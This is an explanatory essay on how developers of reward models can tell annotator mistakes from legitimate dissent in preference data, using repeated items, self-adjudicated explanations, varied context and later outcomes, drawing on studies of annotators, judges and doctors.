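D is also lower if the developer will only train a single default from ordinary comparisons. In the example with the medium reply, this training results in the detailed reply with or without the thirty responses. The responses help much more if the developer will use them to find out what to ask users or which context to record.

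For the rental contract, suppose the developer considers the two values of q equally likely. Keeping and discarding then both have an expected loss of 0.5 per response. If the developer could learn which value is right, the expected loss would fall to 0.25, so the information would be worth up to 0.25 per response. For the everyday questions and the medicine, the same information would be worth nothing, because it wouldn't change the choice.

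## Asking again, asking why and varying the context

In the rental contract case, the developer would benefit from knowing how many of the dissenting annotators had a reason. The developer can't find this out by collecting more responses of the same kind, but can go back to the annotators and ask something different.

### Asking the same person twice

Suppose all 100 annotators in the running example judge the detailed reply A and the short reply B again a few weeks later. All three rows of the earlier table of ε and c predict a 70/30 split in both rounds, but each row implies a different number of annotators who change their answer.

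| Error rate ε | Share with private context c | Chose A twice | Chose B twice | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 61 | 21 | 18 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

In the top row, for example, one annotator gives two different answers with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. If the developer counts 18 changes, the top and bottom rows become very unlikely. The developer still can't tell from the count which side is right, because replacing ε with 1 − ε leaves the probability of a change the same.

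The same idea works without assuming one error rate for everyone. Let p be an annotator's own probability of choosing A, with an average of 0.7 across annotators. The variance of a single response then splits into two parts:

0.7 × 0.3 = variance of p between annotators + average of p(1 − p)

The last term measures how much one annotator's answers vary, and equals half the share of annotators who change their answer. In the middle row, it is 0.09 out of a total of 0.21. The remaining 0.12, a little over half the total, comes from stable differences between annotators.

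This calculation assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. If half the annotators recognise the pair and repeat their earlier choice, the number of changes in the top row falls from 42 to 21, and random slips start to look like the case in the middle row.

Studies that repeat items find stable differences between annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the replies in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the two results aren't directly comparable because a tolerance of one point is generous on a five-point scale.

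Consistency also depends on how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same replies again after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were much less consistent than their "much better" ones, and the researchers used only the latter to test models. This makes the test cleaner, but a weak preference isn't an error. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that if two replies' scores differ by 0.2, a person will change her answer about half the time when asked again.

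### Answers without a preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered only because they were asked. Such answers are known as non-attitudes.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in preference data. They distinguish these from constructed preferences (formed on the spot), measurement artefacts (such as misreading the item) and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

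Ghafouri and colleagues ran their test-retest analysis on PRISM, whose participants scored replies out of 100 without guidelines on what makes a reply good (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They searched for people who had scored replies to nearly the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart, and found 136 pairs. Requiring the same prompt, reply and model left 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers don't report how much time passed between the two scores.

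| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that just repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

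The 57% is a share of 44 inconsistent cases, so it doesn't mean that 57% of annotations are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the cases themselves. They considered the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether several criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They judged a preference implausible when they couldn't think of one. But private context is a reason that an outsider doesn't see, so failing to think of a reason is weak evidence that none existed. One annotator scored an accurate reply about whether you can bury a geocache twice, giving it 89 points on one occasion and 15 on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because nothing was wrong with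 the reply. The annotator may have wanted an explanation the first time and a plain yes or no the second. The three scores for "Hello" are harder to justify, although someone who scored each greeting against other replies on the screen might produce them.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They did the same with seven of the eight factual cases, but with none of the 18 cases with other content. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but it partly results from their method, because they used content type to help assign the categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

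The paper's broader finding, that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on over half of the pairs of similar prompts, also needs careful interpretation. Of the 135 conflicting pairs with identical prompts, 70 had different replies, which may have deserved different scores. The paper gives two very different totals for what it describes as the same similarity threshold: 136 conflicts among 683 pairs (20%), and 24,138 among 43,933 (55%).

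### The same request in different words

In a second test, Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people judge equivalent prompts alike. They used ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One researcher judged that three of seven pairs of similar prompts made the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores for one of these pairs were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for that pair were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group as well as individuals.

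In each of the other four pairs, the researcher judged one prompt more harmful, but 8% of responses scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher. Some of these annotators may have had a reason. In one pair, both prompts asked about household objects that people use to injure themselves, and one added that the writer wanted to avoid the risks. The researcher expected this addition to make the prompt less harmful, but an annotator who scored it 45 points higher than the other may have worried that the writer was the person at risk.

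These annotators all lived in the US and rated prompts in English, so the results don't directly show how often wording changes a choice between two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a survey that included replies as well, but it had only 15 participants. Two of them (about 13%) gave equivalent items scores at least 15 points apart.

The finding that filtering flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts comes from a different measure. The researchers divided the spread of each annotator's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread in random sets of her scores, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency. Annotators below the median ratio gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than those above it, so removing the less consistent group makes the labels stricter.

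But the scores within a theme are for different prompts. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about where a chief executive studied and 90 to a request for a child's home address has appropriately spread her privacy scores widely. People with a lenient view of harm may also have widely spread scores, because they reserve high scores for the worst prompts. The filter would then remove a viewpoint along with any noise. The source of the 18.6% is also unclear. In simulated panels of five, 17 labels flipped when the researchers used only the more consistent annotators and 11 when they used only the less consistent ones, but the paper doesn't connect these counts to the percentage.

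Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models. Their evidence is stronger for measuring consistency than for removing inconsistent annotators.

Measuring inconsistency is fairly cheap. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even with 20, the estimate for someone who is consistent 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Screening annotators in advance is unlikely to replace repeating items, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency.

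### Slips, changing circumstances and stable mistakes

Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid response. It is not sufficient because Hugo, who overrates short replies, will pass every repeat test, and so will someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

Annotators can also be right without being consistent. Suppose Dana is on her phone in 30% of her sessions and wants the short reply only then. She may choose the short reply on Monday and the detailed one on Thursday, and be right both times. If her circumstances on the two days are unrelated, she changes her answer 42% of the time, as often as Ben, who makes a mistake in 30% of his judgements.

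Repeating items at two intervals can tell Ben and Dana apart. The table shows how often each annotator would change their choice between a short and a detailed reply, assuming they don't remember their first answer.

| Annotator | Cause of choosing the short reply | Changes within a session | Changes between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Random slips | 42% | 42% |
| Dana | On her phone in some sessions | 0% | 42% |
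| Erin | Always on her phone | 0% | 0% |
| Hugo | Overrates short replies | 0% | 0% |

Erin and Hugo still look the same. Dana also looks the same as an annotator who misreads long replies only when tired, because both are consistent within a session but change between sessions. To tell these people apart, a developer needs to know why they chose as they did.

### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

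*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure for separating errors from valid variation. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs was true, false or undetermined, given the first. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, producing 1,933 explanations in total.

At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still thought their own explanation made sense. This is close to the test of careful reflection.

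In one example, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "false" because the stated price was 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two others pointed out that the text gives no upper limit. In the second round, the first annotator rejected their own explanation, even though two of the other three accepted it.

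Annotators confirmed 89% of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels that the 500 items had received, 129 (14.7%) were errors. (The paper also says that annotators identified errors in 188 items, which is more than 129 labels could cover, so that count probably includes items where someone took back an explanation but the label remained.) Much of the disagreement remained after the researchers removed the errors, with an average of 1.5 labels per item. The error rate doesn't apply to ordinary data, because the researchers drew the items from a collection already known for disagreement.

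Annotators who withdraw a label after reading other people's explanations may have noticed a slip, but they may also have met an argument they had never considered or come to doubt a reasonable minority reading. Annotators can also keep defending a mistake. Of the 153 explanations for "undetermined" that somebody's verdict ruled out, 92 failed only because the other annotators rejected them. The data can't show whether those 92 were mistakes or valid readings that the others missed.

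Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Basis for the ranking | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| How a small model's confidence in the label developed during training | 24 |
| How many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen the label | 35 |
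| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 46 |
| Approval from the other three annotators | 47 |

GPT-4 did almost as well as the other annotators by this measure, and today's much stronger models may do better. But only GPT-4 and an older model were given the explanations, so GPT-4's lead over the small model is partly due to better information. A developer who deleted the top 100 labels on GPT-4's list would have removed 54 that weren't errors, nearly all of them from items with several valid labels.

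### Reasons invented afterwards

An explanation helps only if it relates to why the annotator chose the label. Some earlier projects asked new people to explain labels that others had given. Weber-Genzel and colleagues object that these explanations may not match the original annotators' reasons, so they asked annotators to explain their own labels while labelling.

People can be wrong about their own reasons too. Psychologists have asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Many didn't notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. An annotator who picked a long reply because it looked impressive may sincerely write that it was more thorough.

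The second round of VariErr doesn't fully solve this, because it tests whether an explanation makes sense, and an invented reason can make sense too. Annotators in VariErr can at least check an explanation against the two sentences they all see. But if Dana writes "I was on my phone", the other annotators will agree that this is a sensible reason to want a short reply, but can't tell whether it is true.

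A developer can treat a stated reason as a prediction. If Dana's explanation is right, she should choose short replies in other pairs from the same session and go back to detailed ones at her desk. If she chooses short replies everywhere, the phone doesn't explain much. Hugo might give the same explanation in good faith, but his choices wouldn't change with the device. To check this, the developer has to record the circumstances or, better, vary them.

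### Showing annotators different background information

In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) varied what annotators knew about the same item. During the 2016 US presidential election, they selected 562 political tweets and asked crowdworkers whether each author supported Donald Trump, supported Hillary Clinton or was neutral. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw part of the author's profile, the full profile, two earlier tweets, two earlier political tweets, or the author's registered party. At least three people judged each tweet under each of the six conditions.

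Within each condition, 82% to 88% of responses matched the majority label. But the majority label was the same across all six conditions for only 43% of tweets, so much of the disagreement came from what the researchers had chosen to show annotators.

Their model extends the error tables of Dawid and Skene with a second table for the context. The true label first passes through the context, which determines how the author appears to a perfect annotator. That apparent label then passes through the real annotator, who may misjudge it:

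P(response | true label) = sum over apparent labels of P(apparent label | true label, context) × P(response | apparent label, annotator)

The model estimated that, to someone who sees only the tweet, a Trump supporter appears to support Trump about 65% of the time and neutral about 35%. Suppose an annotator reports what she sees correctly 90% of the time and picks each of the other two labels 5% of the time. She then answers "neutral" for about 35% of Trump supporters (0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.05), and missing context accounts for over 90% of those answers. A model without the second table would estimate her accuracy on Trump supporters at 60%, as if she were careless. ConStance can separate annotator error from missing context because each annotator works under several conditions and each condition has many annotators.

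The researchers trained a classifier on the resulting labels and tested it on 318 other Twitter users. Its average F1 score, which combines how many supporters a classifier finds with how often it is right when it labels someone a supporter, was 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the best classifier trained on majority votes. Most of the gain didn't depend on modelling the context, since a version that estimated only the annotators' error tables scored 0.75 and gave equally good probabilities. Nobody had interviewed the users, so the test labels were also the researchers' best estimates from everything they could find.

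More context did not always improve judgements. Workers who knew the author's party had one of the two highest rates of agreement, but knowing it led them to see support for a candidate in tweets that didn't express any. The researchers looked at 90 tweets whose labels differed between conditions and found that workers who knew the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text.

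Dana has information that the developer lacks, but ConStance addresses the opposite problem, in which crowdworkers lacked information that the researchers had. The model also assumes one true label per item, so it treats every effect of context as distortion. In the running example, with "reading on a phone" as a condition, it would treat the detailed reply as the better one and the choice of the short reply as a distortion.

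The experimental design is still useful without that assumption. A developer could tell a random half of the annotators that the user is in a hurry and the rest that the user has plenty of time. A large difference between the groups would show that the user's situation affects which reply people choose. To check that the hurry isn't just making annotators misread, the developer could also vary how long they have to read. If short replies become more popular when the user is in a hurry but annotators have plenty of time, the annotators are probably responding to the user's needs. If short replies become more popular when only the annotators are rushed, misreading is more likely. Imagined circumstances may not affect people as strongly as real ones, and this design tests only contexts that someone has thought of.

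### Changing what annotators believe

An annotator's beliefs about the system can also affect her response. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better if the car drives well and much worse if it doesn't, so two people who want the same thing can choose differently if they disagree about how well the car drives.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect preference data. One group watched a video of a simulated car that obeyed the law and overtook safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for mistakes.

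People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we take one person at random from each of these two groups and ignore ties, the one who saw the crash leans further towards caution about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people, and the analysis included only responses given with extremely high confidence. If the videos also changed how confident people felt, the remaining responses may not be fully comparable between groups.

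The experiment makes it plausible that some dissent in preference data comes from different expectations about the model. A person who chooses the cautious clip because she thinks the car drives badly isn't being careless and might well stand by her choice on reflection. But if the car drives well, a developer who takes her choice at face value will conclude that she cares less about speed than she does.

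These beliefs are easier to handle than most private context, because the developer often knows whether they are true. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the system's known limits and showing them how the current version behaves. The developer can then repeat the question. If a response changes, it probably depended on the belief. If it doesn't, the annotator may have another reason for it, or she may not believe what the developer told her.

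### Adjudicating a random sample

A developer can't practically question every annotator about every response, but can investigate a random sample. In conventional adjudication, annotators discuss their reasons until they agree on one label, and anyone who changed their label to reach agreement is counted as having made an error. This assumes there is one right answer. For preference data, it makes more sense to follow Weber-Genzel and colleagues, whose annotators judged each explanation independently, and to allow annotators to conclude that two conflicting responses are both valid.

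Suppose the developer samples 100 dissenting responses from a large dataset with a 70/30 split. Adjudicators contact the annotators, ask about their circumstances, let them reread the replies, and check any facts. They conclude that 60 had a good reason and 25 were errors, and can't decide about the other 15. The share with a good reason, q, is between 60% and 75% in the sample. With sampling error, it could be from about 50% to 83% among all the dissenting responses in the dataset. That is just enough to settle the rental contract case, where the developer should keep dissenting responses if q is above 50%.

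The developer should sample the majority responses as well. If 10 out of 100 sampled majority responses turn out to be errors, then for every 100 responses in the dataset, 7 are majority errors and 7.5 are dissenting errors. Investigating only the dissenting responses would have missed almost half of these errors.

Together, the two samples give an overall error rate of at least 14.5%. The loss corrections discussed earlier relied on an assumed value for this rate. The samples don't show which responses outside them are wrong. The estimate also applies only to this mix of annotators and tasks, so a rate measured on everyday questions may be far off for medical ones.

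If careless annotators are less likely to answer the adjudicators' follow-up questions, the sample will make dissent look better founded than it is. Annotators who have forgotten why they chose a reply may offer a reason that merely sounds right. And if the adjudicators are as impressed by confident writing as the annotators were, they will approve the same errors. Checking facts helps when someone can look up the answer, but the adjudicators may be no better able than the annotators to tell whether a piece of advice will work until somebody follows it.

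## Using outcomes to test whether the human knew something

Later events sometimes show whether a judgement was right. A program may crash, a forecast may come true, or a patient who was sent home may come back. Where such outcomes exist, a developer can check people's judgements without relying on the reasons they give. Researchers who study judges and doctors have developed one test for mistakes that no private information could justify, and another for whether people know something that the data leave out.

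### Why a judge always has an excuse

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will return to court. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) works out when an outsider can tell from such decisions that a judge predicts badly. Suppose a judge detains a man who is low-risk according to a statistical model. She may have misjudged him, but she may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the model's data, or she may consider a missed court date worse than the model's designers do.

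In a draft of the paper, Rambachan (2022) proves that unlimited variation in the judge's standards or unlimited private information can each explain any pattern of decisions. If every recorded fact about a defendant can change how much the judge minds each kind of mistake, she can have a different standard for every type of defendant. This explanation requires only that the people she detained could have been at least as risky as similar people she released. Private information can also explain any pattern because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done, so the judge may have perfect foresight and everyone she detained would have missed court. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, except that here the researcher sees some outcomes as well as the behaviour.

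Rambachan makes error testable by limiting how far a judge's preferences and private information can explain her decisions. The researcher assumes that some characteristics affect those decisions only through the judge's predictions. For example, a judge may prefer to be lenient towards young people, but consider a long criminal record only because it helps her predict who will miss court. The researcher also needs an upper limit on how many of the detained defendants would have missed court, which can come from the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges.

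### A misranking in numbers

Suppose some defendants of the same age and race have short criminal records and others have long ones. The court assigns judges at random, so every judge sees the same mix. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants with short records, and nine of those 90 miss court. The ten she detained might all have missed it too, so if everyone with a short record were released, at most 19 in every 100 would miss court.

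A stricter judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants with short records, and 6 of those 60 miss court. At most 13 of the 40 she detains (32.5%) would have missed court. She also releases 50 of every 100 defendants with long records, and 20 of those 50 (40%) miss court.

A judge who predicts accurately and gives mistakes the same weight in both groups releases defendants whose risk, given everything she knows about them, is below some threshold, and detains the rest. The average risk must then be at most the threshold among the people she released and at least the threshold among those she detained. The stricter judge's threshold would have to be at least 40% and at most 32.5%, which is impossible.

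Private information doesn't justify the judge's decisions, because these average risks already reflect whatever she noticed in the courtroom. If she had detained ten of the defendants with long records whom she released, and released ten of those with short records whom she detained, she could have expected fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail.

The general condition applies to defendants who are alike in everything that may affect the judge's preferences:

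highest rate of missed court dates in any released group ≤ lowest ceiling for any detained group

Rambachan proves that if this holds, all the judge's decisions would be sensible under some combination of private information and preferences about how bad each kind of mistake is. So a judge who passes the test has a possible justification, but it may not be the true explanation for the decisions.

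The test allows for any private information that helps the judge predict the outcome, but it assumes that nothing outside the data affects how the judge values detaining or releasing a defendant. A judge may therefore fail the test without having made a prediction mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances, which the data don't record. A single parent may be more likely to miss court and also, in the judge's view, worse to lock up. If many of the released defendants with long records were single parents, the judge's decisions could show a misranking even though every prediction was correct.

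### What the test found in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Together they decided 243,118 cases, and each heard at least 5,000. There were still too few cases to compare defendants with identical records, since the full sample of judges had only about four for each combination of characteristics. So Rambachan trained a model on other judges' cases and used it to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk.

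The published paper estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Rambachan and Ludwig report how the figure for missed court dates varies with what judges may care about for its own sake.

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
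| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These percentages are corrected for the failures that testing 25 judges will produce by chance. Without that correction, about half of the judges failed. When the researchers counted re-arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% did. The 20% (five of the 25 judges) is therefore a cautious minimum. It covers only the busiest judges, and New York has since changed its bail rules.

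The judges who failed the test treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Every judge's largest misranking involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and most of these cases involved black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants in the middle of the risk range, all the judges passed.

Rambachan compared the judges' decisions with a statistical rule that releases everyone below a chosen level of predicted risk. Replacing the judges with the rule only at the extremes of predicted risk, where they made their mistakes, improved the worst-case result by up to 20% and never made it worse. Replacing the same judges on every case made the worst-case result no better, or up to 25% worse, when an unnecessary detention was counted as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date.

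Rambachan suggests that on ordinary cases the judges may have had useful information that the rule lacked. Part of the apparent loss may also reflect uncertainty, since "worst-case" here means the lowest result compatible with the data, which contain no outcomes for detained defendants. But it is fairly clear that evidence of annotators' errors on one kind of item doesn't justify overriding them on the rest.

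### Telling apart cases that look the same

The opposite question is whether a person's judgements contain something that an algorithm could not have got from its inputs. Meehl's doctor, who knew about the professor's broken leg, obviously had such information, but most experts who overrule a formula can't point to anything so clear. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test whether human judgements still predict the outcome among cases that look the same to the algorithm:

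1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Measure how far the human judgements in these pairs were from the outcomes.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgements, then measure the error again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled judgements did better than the real ones. If they rarely did, the person was telling the paired cases apart by something that the inputs leave out.

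Suppose there are 20 pairs in which a doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need a hospital bed. If she has no information beyond the recorded inputs, she will pick the right patient in about ten pairs. Her chance of getting at least 16 right by luck is about 0.6%. Pairs in which she admitted both patients don't affect the result, because swapping two identical judgements changes nothing.

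Alur and colleagues used the test on emergency-room decisions about patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals have a risk score for these patients, based on nine inputs. The outcome was whether, in retrospect, the patient should have been admitted. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information the score lacked. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have taken the doctors out of the decision and lost that information.

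This test needs no assumption about what the doctor wants, but it needs an outcome for every case, which the data on detained defendants can't provide. It can also give a false positive if the paired cases differ in their recorded data and the doctor responds to those differences. Even if the result is a true positive, an algorithm with more inputs might capture what the doctors knew, because they may have used something in the patient's file that the score's nine inputs omit.

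### Using the human only where it helps

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) turns the idea into a method for combining human and algorithmic predictions. No two chest X-rays are identical, so the method sorts cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome noticeably better than giving every case the same prediction. Within each group, it fits a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the human judgement. If the judgement is uninformative, its weight in the formula is zero.

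Suppose 100 patients look the same to every model, and half of them have a collapsed lung. The best a model can do is give each a probability of 50%, for an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor says that half of them have a collapsed lung, and she is right 80% of the time whichever answer she gives. Using her answer to predict either 80% or 20% lowers the error to 0.16. Alur and colleagues prove that, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping, the error always falls by at least

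4 × (covariance of judgement and outcome)²

The covariance measures how closely the two move together. Here it is 0.15, which gives 0.09, the same improvement as in the example. A doctor who was wrong 80% of the time would be just as useful, because the formula would give her answers a negative weight. We can use outcomes to distinguish a reliable person from one who is reliably wrong, which we can't do using agreement between annotators.

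In their experiment with X-rays, doctors were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but the doctors' judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify these patients in advance. Human judgement also added substantial value when several models agreed. Yeh and colleagues reversed annotators' labels in HH-RLHF when every reward model contradicted them. The X-ray results are a reason for caution about doing this, because models that learned from similar data can all lack the same fact.

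The doctor in such a case may have examined the patient, or she may read X-rays better than the models do. Either would make her answer useful, but only the examination is private context, because a better model would read the X-rays as well as she does. The method also accepts free text in place of a yes or no, so a developer could use it to check whether annotators' written reasons predict outcomes. Earlier methods could check only whether the reasons made sense.

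### Knowing something and still being wrong

Return to the stricter judge, and suppose that we somehow learn what the people she detained would have done.

| Defendants | Released | Of those, missed court | Detained | Of those, would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with short records | 60 | 6 (10%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| 100 with long records | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |

In both groups, the people she detained were much riskier than the people she released. She clearly saw something in them that isn't in their records, and with enough cases she would pass the test for private knowledge. She still fails the misranking test, because she released people with a 40% risk and detained people with a 25% risk.

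The judge's 110 releases led to 26 missed court dates. A rule based only on the length of the record could have released all 100 defendants with short records and ten of the others at random, for an average of 21.5 missed dates. Choosing those ten from the defendants she would have released would have lowered the average to 20. The rule alone would therefore have done better than the judge, and using her decisions would have improved it further.

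An annotator can also have both useful private knowledge and a bias. An experienced programmer may recognise a library that fails under heavy traffic, which the reward model hasn't learned to detect, and also overrate code written in the style she was taught. Her choices would then predict crashes among programs the model scores equally. A developer who took this as proof that her disagreements with the model are correct would also train it on her taste in style. Discarding her judgements because of that bias would lose the warning about the library.

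### When acting changes the outcome

Many decisions affect what happens next, whereas a diagnosis doesn't change whether a lung has collapsed. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University, who used algorithmic alerts to find students in difficulty and then decided how to help. In a randomized trial with 1,037 students, the programme raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial with significant gains. The five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

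Schechtman and colleagues used a version of Alur and colleagues' test to see whether advisers' choices of intervention were related to later grades and persistence among students with similar records. Five of the 20 interventions met the standard, although with that many tested, a few could do so by chance. The researchers estimate that advisers plausibly targeted two out of three of their interventions using information that the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes support this, since they often mention money problems, career plans or personal circumstances.

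But the test is weaker here than in the hospital. If tutoring works, students who receive it will do better than similar students who don't, so the intervention will predict the outcome even if advisers assign it at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can never show that an action was expertly targeted, and they treat a positive result as necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting. The trial doesn't solve this, because it randomized who entered the programme, not who received which intervention. To find out whether advisers target interventions well, the university could let them choose for some students and assign the same interventions at random to others.

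Testing is even harder when the results of one person's advice are never seen. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, considers a decision-maker and an adviser, such as a government and its opposition. An observer sees what the government did, how it turned out and what the opposition recommended. If both simply recommend what they think best, the observer can't determine whether following the opposition would have been better, because the opposition's option is never tried when the two disagree.

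Babichenko then supposes that both sides care only about winning the observer's test, and that one of them knows everything the other does and more. If they choose at the same time, some scoring rule identifies the better-informed side in the long run. If one chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring rule works in general. Even when a rule works, the decision-maker makes bad choices in order to look well informed. With two options, no rule that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and tossing a coin already achieves half.

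These results assume that the observer cannot intervene. A developer can often try both options, for example by running both programs. Where that is impossible, the developer can sometimes follow the annotator's choice in a random sample of disagreements, which is reasonable for restaurant recommendations but much less so for drug doses.

### Which annotations an outcome can settle

This test probably works best for code. A developer could collect 200 pairs of programs that the reward model scores equally, have an annotator choose one from each pair, and later check which program in each pair failed less often in use. If she chose the more reliable program in 120 pairs, luck is a poor explanation, because someone guessing would get at least 120 right only about three times in a thousand. The same method would work for forecasts, and for diagnoses that a later test can confirm.

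If outcomes are available, the developer might train on them directly instead of on the annotator's judgements, as in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The annotator's judgement is useful when outcomes arrive late or are hard to observe. The developer can then check outcomes for a sample of items to learn on which kinds of items her dissent is informative, and rely on it for similar items that nobody has checked yet.

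The outcome must also be what the annotator was trying to judge. Under New York's rules, judges must consider only whether the defendant will return to court, but few annotation instructions are so narrow. An annotator might reject a working program because nobody will be able to maintain it. If the developer scores her only on whether the program crashes, her rejection will look like an error, even though she didn't predict a crash.

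Matters of taste and value have no such outcome, so no later event will settle whether Dana should have received the short reply. The developer can ask whether she was satisfied with it, but her answer is another judgement. The misranking test doesn't help either, because any feature of a reply may affect what she wants as well as what she believes, so no feature is evidence of belief alone. Many replies raise questions of fact as well as questions of taste or value. When annotators disagree about a reply on a painkiller, evidence about patients can eventually show who was right about the dose, but not whether the reply should have been gentler.
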